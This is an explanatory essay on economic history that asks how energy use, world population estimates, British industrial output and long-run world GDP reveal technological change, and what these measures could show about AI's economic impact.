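AI could also change life a great deal while energy use stayed flat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. If computers became as efficient, ten artificial minds for every American would add about 4,000 kilocalories per person a day, less than two percent of the current total. Today's hardware is much less efficient, but useful thought doesn't inherently require energy on the scale of smelting iron. A new drug or a better crop variety could affect millions of people and barely change the index.

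Contucci and colleagues find that GDP per unit of energy in advanced economies has risen almost in a straight line for about forty years, while personal computers, the internet and mobile phones spread. AI might continue the trend by improving factories, freight and power grids, and energy use could then fall even as AI's effects grew.

Contucci and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, in which energy capture rises faster than output, as it did in early industrial England. This could happen because AI systems, like early steam engines, are profitable before anyone fully understands the science behind them, and companies may run them with little regard for energy use. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers propose that governments regularly track GDP per unit of energy and that companies report how much energy their AI systems use.

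## World population

Economists use world population as an index of technology for most of history because few other figures exist for the whole world and because, before about 1800, better technology mostly raised the number of people a society could feed. Energy captured per person does not show that number.

### How technology turned into people

In a Malthusian economy, a better plow or a new crop makes people richer for a while. More of their children survive, the larger population shares the same land, and income per person falls back to about its old level, so the lasting effect is a larger population. The historian Sean Manning, quoted in *Flipping the Narrative in ‘Slouching Towards Utopia’*, sees this pattern in places with good records, such as England since the Domesday Book and Babylonia under Persian rule. Wages there tended to move in the opposite direction from population.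 An ordinary worker might consume twice as much in the best times as in the worst.

However, population does not rise in proportion to technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models output as depending on technology, population and a fixed amount of land. If land's share of output is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling the population cuts income per person by about 21 percent. Inventions that raise output by 26 percent therefore allow the population to double without lowering income per person, and doubling the level of technology allows it to grow eightfold.

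The economist Brad DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, builds an index of technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. This is Kremer's formula with land's share set at one-half. DeLong presents the square root as a compromise between income per person, which leaves population out, and total output, which counts it in full, but he would not insist on that exponent. World population grew about 5.3-fold between 1 CE and 1800. If income per person was the same at both dates, technology improved 2.3-fold by DeLong's index and 1.7-fold with Kremer's own value for land's share.

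### Estimates of ancient populations

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and spread in the nineteenth. Many figures for earlier dates come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones gave totals for the world's countries at intervals of a century or half-century. They jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

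The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, works out how McEvedy and Jones probably arrived at their numbers. Where possible, they started from the first census and worked backward. Doing this well requires subtracting births and adding back deaths and departures, as E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield did for England from 1841 back to 1541. Most countries lack the records for this, so McEvedy and Jones assumed steady growth, gave places that seemed similar the same growth rate, or judged how many people an economy of a given type could support. For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and censuses from 1871, but their figures go back to 400 BCE. Their figures for England rise by exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century.

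Later compilers reused much of the atlas's data. HYDE, a population and land-use database that environmental scientists often use, draws on it. Angus Maddison also used it for the population figures he needed to estimate world GDP. According to Guinnane, Maddison changed only 23 percent of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben rejected the atlas's data because McEvedy and Jones had chosen a total partly for how well it fitted a smoothly rising curve.

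Published estimates of world population agree quite closely. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds that independent estimates for dates between 400 and 1850 CE lie within 10 percent of their average, while the spread for 1 CE is about 30 percent. Nielsen concludes that the data since 1 CE are exceptionally good. Guinnane replies that McEvedy and Jones's agreement with earlier totals is "largely by construction", because they wanted their figures to be consistent with those totals. When estimates are based on one another, close agreement does not show that they are accurate.

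Manning points out that historians can't agree on the population of the Americas in 1492 within a factor of five, and that they took decades to agree on the Roman Empire's within a factor of two. Regional errors this large can be hard to see in world totals. McEvedy and Jones put 14 million people in the Americas in 1500, out of a world total of 425 million. Five times as many would raise the world total by only 13 percent, but if the total for 1600 is right, world growth in the sixteenth century would fall by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12 percent a year.

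When population is used as an index of technology, inferring it from the type of economy is a more serious problem than the size of the errors. A population figure inferred this way reflects a historian's opinion of a society's technology, so it is not independent evidence of that technology.

### Industrialization in the population figures

The table shows the totals that Kremer uses, in millions. They come from McEvedy and Jones up to 1900.

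| Period | From | To | Multiple | Growth per year | Ratio to previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 545 | 1.28 | 0.25% | – |
| 1600–1700 | 545 | 610 | 1.12 | 0.11% | 0.5 |
| 1700–1800 | 610 | 900 | 1.48 | 0.39% | 3.5 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 1,625 | 1.81 | 0.59% | 1.5 |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625 | 5,333 | 3.28 | 1.32% | 2.2 |

The nineteenth century, which has a sharp break in energy captured per person, is unremarkable for population growth. Its population increase would have taken about 152 years at the eighteenth-century growth rate, so the discontinuity is 52 years, compared with 415 for energy. The twentieth century has a larger discontinuity of 111 years, even though the table stops at 1990. The eighteenth century's high ratio is partly due to disasters in the seventeenth, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and China lost about 20 million people around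 the fall of the Ming dynasty. Measured against the average growth rate for 1500 to 1700, the eighteenth century still has a discontinuity of about 115 years.

The break is weak partly because most of the world had not industrialized by 1900, and partly because population growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years. By Kremer's figures, population grew 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600.

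### An equation that reaches infinity

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois proposed an equation for this acceleration in 1960. Flies in a bottle breed more slowly as they crowd one another. People can communicate and cooperate, von Foerster argued, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the limits of its environment and grow faster. Let y be the population, s a constant and B an exponent:

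growth rate = s × y^B

- If B is 0, the growth rate is always s. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.
- If B is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up as the population rises, but less than in proportion. With B at 0.5, a population four times as large grows twice as fast.
- If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so twice as many people grow twice as fast.

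Any B above 0 makes the projected population infinite at a finite date. The growth rate is (dy/dt) ÷ y, so the equation can also take the form dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting population y₀ gives

1 ÷ y^B = 1 ÷ y₀^B − s × B × t

The right-hand side falls steadily with time and reaches zero when t = 1 ÷ (s × B × y₀^B), and y grows without limit as t approaches that value. Since s × y₀^B is the initial growth rate, this time equals 1 ÷ (B × initial growth rate). A population initially growing by 1 percent a year would reach this point in 100 years if B is 1, and in 200 years if B is 0.5.

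Doubling times lead to the same conclusion. When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the world had 100 million people around 1 CE and took 1,000 years to double, the second doubling would take 500 years and the third 250.

| Year | Years to next doubling | Invented population (millions) | McEvedy and Jones (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 170 |
| 1000 | 500 | 200 | 265 |
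| 1500 | 250 | 400 | 425 |
| 1750 | 125 | 800 | 720 |
| 1875 | 62.5 | 1,600 | 1,325 |

The infinitely many doubling times add up to only 2,000 years, so the population would become infinite around the year 2000. With B at 0.5, each doubling would take 71 percent as long as the last, and the population would become infinite around 3400. With B at 0, the doubling times would have no finite total. The invented series stays fairly close to the historical estimates for nearly nineteen centuries, although nothing in it corresponds to the steam engine.

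Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They found an exponent B of almost exactly 1, which made the population infinite in late 2026. They chose Friday, November 13, because it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen notes that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The true margin is wider because the date depends heavily on B. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve equivalent to a B of about 0.85 also fits reasonably well and reaches infinity around 2100.

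Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the original paper with von Foerster, whose forecast was tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. His larger point was that societies adapt, so past data alone cannot predict their future.

### Kremer's test

Von Foerster's equation described faster growth without giving an economic reason for it. In 1993, Michael Kremer explained it by combining the Malthusian mechanism with a theory of invention. Discovering an idea takes the same resources whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.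 Because technology limits population, the percentage growth rate of population is also proportional to its size, so B is 1.

Kremer tested this with world population estimates for 37 periods, beginning a million years ago. He found that the growth rate in percent was about 0.52 times the population in billions. A world of half a billion people would grow by about 0.26 percent a year, and one of three billion by about 1.6 percent. If technology had advanced independently of population, larger populations would not have grown faster. Starting from the 3.02 billion people of 1960, this relationship gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date. When Kremer estimated the exponent B from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He advised treating these estimates cautiously.

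The data are those Guinnane criticizes, but the criticism weakens this result less than one might expect. Kremer argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship, because an underestimate of population makes the growth that follows look too fast. He added that filling gaps with steady exponential growth would also count against his model, which predicts accelerating growth. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but those also rely partly on guesswork. The judgments about how many people each economy could support may have built some of the link between technology and population into the numbers.

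Kremer also made a comparison that does not depend on the world totals. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Columbus sailed, and the regions did rank in order of size. The Old World led, the Americas had cities and calendars, and mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and tools with handles, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But the five regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the model does poorly on the details. It predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas in 1500, while the estimate he uses is 0.36.

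If Kremer is right, industrialization continued an acceleration that had been under way since prehistory. When he tests for a break in 1800 using all the data, he cannot reject a single relationship before and after that date. He does find a break if he drops the observations after 1960. He thinks it plausible that research became more productive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions arrived together.

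Nielsen concludes more definitely that the Industrial Revolution did nothing to boost the growth of world population. When B is 1, a plot of 1 divided by population falls in a straight line, and a sudden takeoff would bend it downward. Nielsen finds a straight line from 1400 to 1950, with no bend at the Industrial Revolution. The conclusion goes further than this evidence, because growth had to keep accelerating to stay on the line, and industrialization may have made that possible after 1800.

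Nielsen also needs three curves to cover 12,000 years, with long transitions between them. On the first curve, population was growing by 0.25 percent a year in 500 BCE and, by the rule above, would have become infinite about 400 years later. Growth slowed instead, and Nielsen's next curve begins in 500 CE with a rate of 0.07 percent. If these early figures are roughly right, the world left one path toward infinite population two thousand years before it left von Foerster's.

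### Richer people, fewer children

Kremer's table shows growth peaking at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and slowing to 1.8 percent in the 1980s. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that von Foerster's equation gave fairly accurate totals until about 1993. The equation gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were already 3.0 billion. Because the population started ahead of the forecast, anyone who compared only totals would have noticed the slowdown about thirty years late. By 2020 the equation gave about 27 billion, while the real population was under 8 billion.

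According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve required the population's doubling time to shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025, which is biologically impossible. Growth slowed long before it reached any such limit. According to Cohen, von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level.

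A fuller version of Kremer's model includes the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so once technology improves fast enough, income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, extra money helps more children survive, but as incomes rise further, parents' time is worth more and education matters more, so families have fewer children. Technology can then keep improving while population growth slows.

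After 1870, population is a poor measure of capability. DeLong's index, which multiplies income per person by the square root of population, rises 27-fold between 1870 and 2024. World population grew roughly sixfold, and its square root about 2.5-fold, so income per person accounts for the remaining elevenfold rise. Including income also makes the break in growth, which DeLong dates to 1870, much sharper than it is in population alone. His index grows by 0.33 percent a year from 1770 to 1870 and by at least 2.1 percent a year afterward, a sixfold increase in the growth rate. Other researchers have fitted von Foerster's equation to world output, which also counts income.

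### AI systems as added population

Even very successful AI would barely show up in world population figures. The world has roughly 130 million births a year and just over 8 billion people. If AI ended all deaths tomorrow, population would grow by about 1.6 percent a year, more slowly than in the 1960s. If AI made people richer, they might have even fewer children, and population could fall as technology advanced.

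In Kremer's model, population matters as a supply of inventors, so AI systems that do research would count toward that supply. They could also restore the feedback that ended with the demographic transition. After that transition, richer families no longer had more children, but a richer company can buy more processors and run more copies of a model. If those copies produced ideas that paid for still more copies, B would be above zero again, at least until energy, chips or experiments became the limit.

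Counting AI systems as part of the world population changes what the index measures. Before 1800, population was evidence of how much food and shelter technology could provide. The number of AI systems doesn't show this, but measures the labor available to produce future technology, which might not arrive.

The count also needs a conversion rate between a running model and a person. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer and equates them with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. By that estimate, each copy is worth 7.5 top programmers working at normal speed, but the estimate covers only programming.

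The choice of rate can make the effect on world population negligible or enormous. Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, enough to run about 68 million 700-watt processors all year. This is an illustrative upper limit, because data centers do much besides AI.

| People each processor counts as | Added population | Increase on 8.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 million | 0.1% |
| 1 | 68 million | 0.8% |
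| 10 | 680 million | 8% |
| 100 | 6.8 billion | 84% |

For AI to match the 81 percent rise in world population during the nineteenth century, each processor would have to count as about 96 people. The number of people a processor equals depends heavily on working hours, since a machine that runs all week works 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. It also depends on how many copies of a model the processor can run at once, how fast they work, and which tasks they can do without help. Because it varies by task, no single number fits a model that writes software as well as a hundred people but cannot care for a patient.

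Kremer's reasoning also assumes that each additional person has a separate chance of coming up with a new idea. He acknowledges that a larger population might duplicate more effort, and copies of one AI model are especially likely to do so because they share their training. A thousand copies could finish a thousand known tasks and still produce far fewer new ideas than a thousand different people.

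The result also depends on which population the AI systems are added to. If each processor counts as one person, 68 million AI workers would add less than 1 percent to the world's population. If the world has about ten million full-time researchers, adding those 68 million would make the research workforce nearly eight times as large.

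## British output and the weights that changed the measured speed of industrialization

Population figures leave out how much each person produces. Total output includes this, but adding cloth, bread and iron together requires a weight for each, and the choice of weights affects the measured growth rate. Britain's industrialization is at least as well recorded as any other country's, yet economic historians have revised their estimates of its speed several times since the 1950s, largely because they disagreed about weights and price indices.

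### Early prices and late prices

Economists usually weight goods by their prices, and prices change. Suppose a country makes cotton cloth and other goods, and new machinery lowers the price of the cloth.

| | Early quantity | Late quantity | Early price | Late price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 5 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Other goods | 80 | 120 | 1 | 1 |

At early prices, total output rises by a factor of 3.2, from 100 (5 × 4 + 80 × 1) to 320 (50 × 4 + 120 × 1). At late prices, it doubles from 85 to 170. If the change took sixty years, output grew by 2.0 percent a year at early prices and 1.2 percent at late prices.

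Both calculations are correct. They differ because cotton makes up 20 percent of early output when a unit of it is worth four units of other goods, but only 6 percent when it is worth one. Buyers tend to switch to goods that have become cheaper, so the fastest-growing goods usually have falling prices, and using early prices usually gives faster growth than using late ones. Economists call this the index-number problem. A common compromise is the geometric mean, the square root of 3.2 × 2.0, or about 2.5, which treats the two dates alike but is a convention. The same choice arises for AI services, whose prices are also falling.

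### Hoffmann, Deane and Cole

In 1955, the German economist Walther Hoffmann published an index of British industrial output in which growth accelerated around 1770. In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011) explain that the index grew too fast because Hoffmann had data for only 56 percent of industry and scaled up the weights of those industries until they added up to 100 percent. This nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the rest of industry.

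Suppose cotton and iron together make up 12 percent of industry and grow by 5 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Industry as a whole then grows by about 1.5 percent. Hoffmann's method raises the weight of cotton and iron to 21 percent (12 ÷ 56), which raises measured growth to about 1.9 percent.

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole covered the whole economy in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). They had few direct measures of eighteenth-century output, so they used population for the main trend in agriculture and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index, and foreign trade for export industries. Harley points out in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, a review of the book, that these choices determined the timing of growth in the index. It speeds up in the 1740s because population does, and again in the 1780s and 1790s because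 trade does. When Deane and Cole explained the accelerations by population and trade, their reasoning was nearly circular. Their separate figures for textiles rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their manufacturing index more than doubled.

Deane and Cole calculated real output for the early nineteenth century by dividing estimates of income in current pounds by a price index. If the index falls too far, real output appears to rise too fast. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, calls their price index inappropriate and compares growth accounts from the early 1980s, which relied on Deane and Cole's work, with accounts that use newer data. The table gives both sets of accounts in percent a year. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given combination of inputs.

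| Period | Output, older data | Output, newer data | Productivity, older data | Productivity, newer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1830–1860 (newer data to 1856) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the older figures, the growth rate of British output rises by a factor of 2.5 around 1800 and then levels off. In the newer figures, it rises by a factor of 1.4 around 1800 and 1.5 around 1830. Had output kept growing at its late eighteenth-century rate, the growth of 1800–1830 would have taken about 44 more years by the older figures and 12 by the newer. The newer figures also move the acceleration in productivity to after 1830.

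### The slow-growth view

Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts made most of the downward revisions. In 1982, Harley estimated that industrial output grew by 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year from 1770 to 1815, about a third more slowly than Deane and Cole had found, and by 2.9 to 3.3 percent from 1815 to 1841. Crafts's 1985 estimate for the earlier period was higher, at about 2.15 percent, but he and two colleagues cut it to 1.4 percent in 1989. In 1992, Crafts and Harley settled on 1.5 percent for the earlier period and 3.0 percent for the later one. They corrected Hoffmann's method by scaling up only the industries other than cotton and iron.

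Crafts and Harley kept Deane and Cole's estimate of mid-nineteenth-century national income and worked backward from it with slower growth rates. Their figures therefore also imply that Britain was richer before industrialization, and that it had grown more before 1760.

Total output can grow slowly while a few industries grow very fast, because each industry's contribution to growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of the economy. Cotton output rose about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or 7 percent a year. Yet even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 percent of workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution (Crafts 2014, *Industrialization*). If output per worker had grown by 3 percent a year in those three industries and not at all elsewhere, the national figure would have grown by about 0.4 percent a year. For the three industries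 alone to add one percentage point to national growth, their output per worker would have had to grow by about 7.5 percent a year.

Steam had an even smaller early effect. In 1830, British steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower. Crafts estimates that they added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Their contribution peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent, once high-pressure engines had reduced the coal needed.

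### Radical change and missing output

In "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution" (1992), the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national totals hid a transformation. Employers used more women's and children's labor, and regions specialized. New methods spread in industries that grew slowly, while construction and coal mining expanded quickly with traditional methods, so an industry's growth rate was a poor guide to how much its work had changed.

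Berg and Hudson also thought the totals were too low. The indices omitted glass, pottery, chemicals and much metalworking, all of which had made large technical advances. Small new firms left few records, and price and quantity data missed improvements in quality. They expected these errors to add up instead of canceling out. *Revisions and revolutions*, a chapter on eighteenth-century manufacturing, similarly argues that narrow definitions of technology and the labor force have hidden gains in productivity.

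The economist Peter Temin tested the slow-growth view against trade records. He argued that if only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported those and imported other manufactures. Instead, it exported many other manufactures too, including pottery, silverware and soap. But the records also fit the slow-growth view. Crafts and Harley replied to Temin with a trade model in which a growing population with limited farmland had to import food and pay for it by exporting many kinds of goods, including some from industries with little technical progress.

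Broadberry and colleagues estimated British output year by year. They took crop yields and herd sizes from farm accounts and inventories of dead farmers' possessions, and added series for individual industries, transport, finance and government. Their total broadly agrees with Crafts and Harley's over the long run, though the two estimates differ on when agriculture slowed. In the newer estimate, industrial growth accelerates gradually from about 1740 to 1840. It is a strong check on Crafts and Harley's farm figures but a weaker check on their industrial figures, because it uses nearly the same industrial weights as Crafts. Broadberry and colleagues also assumed that domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any productivity growth in a large sector.

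The project also extended the record back to 1270. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) find that income per person grew by 0.20 percent a year in England before 1700 and by about 0.48 percent a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870.

Later evidence on jobs gave Berg and Hudson some support. More people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than earlier researchers had assumed, so industrial employment grew less afterward and output per industrial worker must have grown more. After re-examining the evidence, Crafts accepts this but still finds the slow-growth view of the whole economy basically intact.

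### Tests for a break in the trend

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) extended these series to 1913 and tested them for breaks. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each series and let the slope, which is the growth rate, change at a few dates.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06 |
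| | 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00 |
| | 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33 |
| | 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09 |
| Total GDP | 1476–1781 | 0.60% | 0.56–0.64 |
| | 1781–1913 | 2.04% | 2.00–2.08 |
| Industrial output | 1446–1781 | 0.67% | 0.65–0.69 |
| | 1781–1913 | 2.66% | 2.61–2.71 |

Growth in total output sped up in 1781, but growth in output per person did not speed up until 1822, because population grew rapidly in between. Growth in output per person had also risen earlier, in 1663, by 0.81 percentage points. That was slightly more than the 0.76-point increase in 1822, but the faster growth lasted only 44 years. Crafts and Mills link this earlier increase to the expansion of trade and the growth of London.

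Over a long enough period, the later break is large by any of the usual measures. At the 1707–1822 growth rate, the rise in GDP per person from 1822 to 1913 would have taken about 256 years longer than it did.

The narrow confidence intervals make the timing look more certain than it is. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from the account by Broadberry and colleagues, and then checked that nearby dates did not fit better. When they used a smoothing method that lets the growth rate drift, the margins of error were so wide that no difference between periods was statistically significant at the usual levels. They also mention an earlier study by David Greasley and two colleagues that allowed two breaks in GDP per person and placed them in 1582 and 1853.

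A curve fits total GDP after 1781 better than a straight line does, with growth peaking at 2.27 percent in 1857 and then declining. Industrial growth peaked earlier, at 2.99 percent in 1842. On this reading, industrialization brought a temporary surge in total output growth as well as a lasting rise above the pre-industrial rate.

Greasley and Oxley define the break differently, as the period from 1780 to 1851, when shocks to industrial output had long-term effects. In other periods, output returned to its earlier trend after a bad year. Crafts and Mills find the same pattern when they fit a straight trend, but not when they fit a curved one. They think a large rise in the growth rate is a better definition of the Industrial Revolution.

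Berg and Hudson doubted that tests on national data could identify industrialization. Crafts had examined seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in the trend growth of industrial output only in Britain and Hungary. Germany and Russia showed no such rise, although other evidence suggested that both had changed rapidly. Berg and Hudson argued that either the data were poor or national growth trends were the wrong place to look. British patents grew by 0.54 percent a year before 1757 and 3.63 percent afterward, a much earlier break than the nineteenth-century one in output per person.

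### Productivity growth before steam

Reconstructing medieval GDP requires estimates for many products. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021, final version 2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson instead infer England's productivity from wages and population, two of the best-recorded series for the period. They use ten-year averages from 1250 to the 1860s. Wages are for unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. Population figures come from manor records and tithing payments before 1540, and from parish records after that.

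In their Malthusian model, a larger population lowers wages, while better technology raises them at any given population. In the simplest version,

w = c + a − α × l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and labor, c is a constant, and α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. With data on wages and population and a value for α, productivity is what remains.

The Black Death can be used to estimate α because the plague killed about a third of the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent.

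From 1300 to 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Technology can't have improved much in between, or the same number of workers would have earned more. After 1630, population could grow without pushing wages back down to the old level.

A fuller version of the model adds capital, plagues and the effect of income on population growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from the data when productivity growth first changed, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800, and 1600 is the most likely date in every main version. Productivity does not grow before then, but grows by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The start date is uncertain, since the simple version gives a 27 percent chance that growth began after 1680.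 The researchers chose 1810 as the date of the later change rather than estimating it.

Even if growth began in the 1680s, it would have preceded the first practical steam engines, which came into use in the early eighteenth century. The engine would therefore be a poor explanation for why growth began, though it could still explain the later acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest other causes, including printing and literacy, the sale of monastery lands, and foreign trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

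The 1600 date is compatible with the break in GDP per person in 1663 because, in a Malthusian economy, population growth can absorb the first gains in productivity and leave income per person unchanged for decades. The same mechanism could explain why wages stagnated during early industrialization, when productivity and the number of workers were both rising. Bouscasse and colleagues present this as an alternative to Friedrich Engels's view that factory owners took the gains.

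The economic historian Gregory Clark reached a very different result by averaging changes in wages, rents and returns on capital. In his series, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which he later corrected, and part to his use of the previous decade's weights rather than an average of the previous and current decades' weights.

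### The falling weight of land

The estimated acceleration of productivity after 1800 also depends on the weights given to land, labor and capital. Bouscasse and colleagues report average productivity growth per decade for three versions of their model.

| Version | From about 1600 to 1800 | After 1810 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor, fixed weights | 4% | 19% | 4.8 |
| Capital added, fixed weights | 3% | 16% | 5.3 |
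| Capital added, weights change after 1760 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had stayed as important to production as before, this growth alone would have cut wages by more than half. Wages rose instead, so a model with fixed weights needs a huge gain in productivity to explain the rise. If land became less important, population growth lowered wages less, and a smaller productivity gain can explain it.

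Land rents help distinguish between these explanations. In the model, total rent equals land's weight multiplied by total output. After 1760, labor and capital grew very rapidly while rents rose only modestly, so land's weight must have fallen. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it dropped from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. They attribute the change to coal-burning steam engines, which freed the energy supply from the limits of Wrigley's organic economy. On this reading, much of the Industrial Revolution's growth came from reduced dependence on scarce land, and less of it from getting more output from the same inputs.

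Changing weights also create an index-number problem for productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues compare each decade's technology with the previous decade's in two ways, first using the old quantities of inputs and then the new ones, and take the geometric mean of the two results. The same method gives 2.5 in the cotton example.

The evidence for a shift away from land is stronger than the evidence that steam engines caused it. Steam power was still scarce in 1830, and much of the coal went to heating. By the mid-nineteenth century, Britain also imported a significant share of its food, which would have held down rents even without engines. The shift may also have started before the 1760s, since coal already supplied most of England's energy by then. The model keeps land's weight constant until that decade because the data on capital begin then. Any earlier saving of land would therefore appear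 in the model as productivity growth, so the growth it shows after 1600 may partly reflect the spread of coal.

A lower weight for land also raised the income that the economy could eventually support. In a version of the model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would have raised wages until population growth stopped the rise. The total increase would have been about fourfold with land at its pre-industrial weight and 19-fold with land at its 1860 weight. In the same version, the wage toward which the economy was heading in 1860 was more than five times the actual wage.

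### Slow early growth as evidence about AI

An economist in 1830 with today's estimates would have seen productivity growing at about 0.2 percent a year, no faster than in the late eighteenth century, and could easily have concluded that the new machines mattered little. Between 1856 and 1873, however, productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year. Kishtainy describes AI's effect on productivity as modest so far and uses this history to argue that companies need time to reorganize before the full gains arrive. He expects them sooner than with steam because the gains from computers came faster.

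The British case shows that AI could be important even if national output has barely responded to it, but not that it will be. Crafts cites the hot-air balloon, which the Montgolfier brothers flew in 1783, as an invention that had little economic effect because its market was small. In 1800, neither balloons nor steam engines had done much for national output, so output figures could not have shown which would transform the economy. Slow growth is stronger evidence against a technology once the technology is widely used. If productivity had still been flat in the 1870s, when steam drove factories, railways and ships, it would have been reasonable to doubt the steam engine's importance.

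Data on particular industries and inputs could distinguish the two cases earlier. By 1830, cotton output had multiplied many times over, while ballooning had no comparable industry. The land-rent evidence suggests that wages' share of national income could be another sign, because labor now limits growth much as land once did. If AI replaced labor as coal replaced land, that share would fall, and the fall could begin while total output was still growing at its usual rate. But a falling wage share can have other causes, such as weaker bargaining power, just as food imports could have held down British rents.

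## World GDP since antiquity: smooth acceleration or separate eras

The world has no equivalent of Britain's farm accounts and parish registers, so economists estimate world GDP before about 1800 by multiplying the estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence. Angus Maddison put subsistence at $400 a year, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. At $400 per person, a population of four million in 10,000 BCE gives a world GDP of $1.6 billion.

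Two models of world GDP since antiquity lead to different expectations about AI. In one, growth has sped up for millennia, and industrialization was part of that acceleration. In the other, history consists of a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and industrialization began the latest one.

### An income for every century

The series that goes back furthest comes from Brad DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998). DeLong takes population from Kremer and income per person since 1820 from Maddison. He infers earlier incomes from population growth, assuming that a relationship from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries also held before then. In that period, world population grew faster as the world got richer, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. Under this relationship, income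 per person is about $340 when population is constant and about $457 when it grows by 0.1 percent a year.

In passages added to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the estimates, DeLong explains why he thinks ancient people were so poor. Settler populations with plenty of land in the Americas grew by 2.5 percent a year, doubling about once a generation. World population grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have had barely enough to replace themselves. Skeletal evidence also suggests poverty, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches before agriculture and today. DeLong describes the procedure as making up data "out of thin air".

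This method uses the population figures twice, to count people and to estimate their income. If a historian overestimates population growth in some century, DeLong's rule also overestimates people's income in that century. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) also objects that DeLong found the relationship in a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, and that it may not hold for the millennia when those conditions prevailed.

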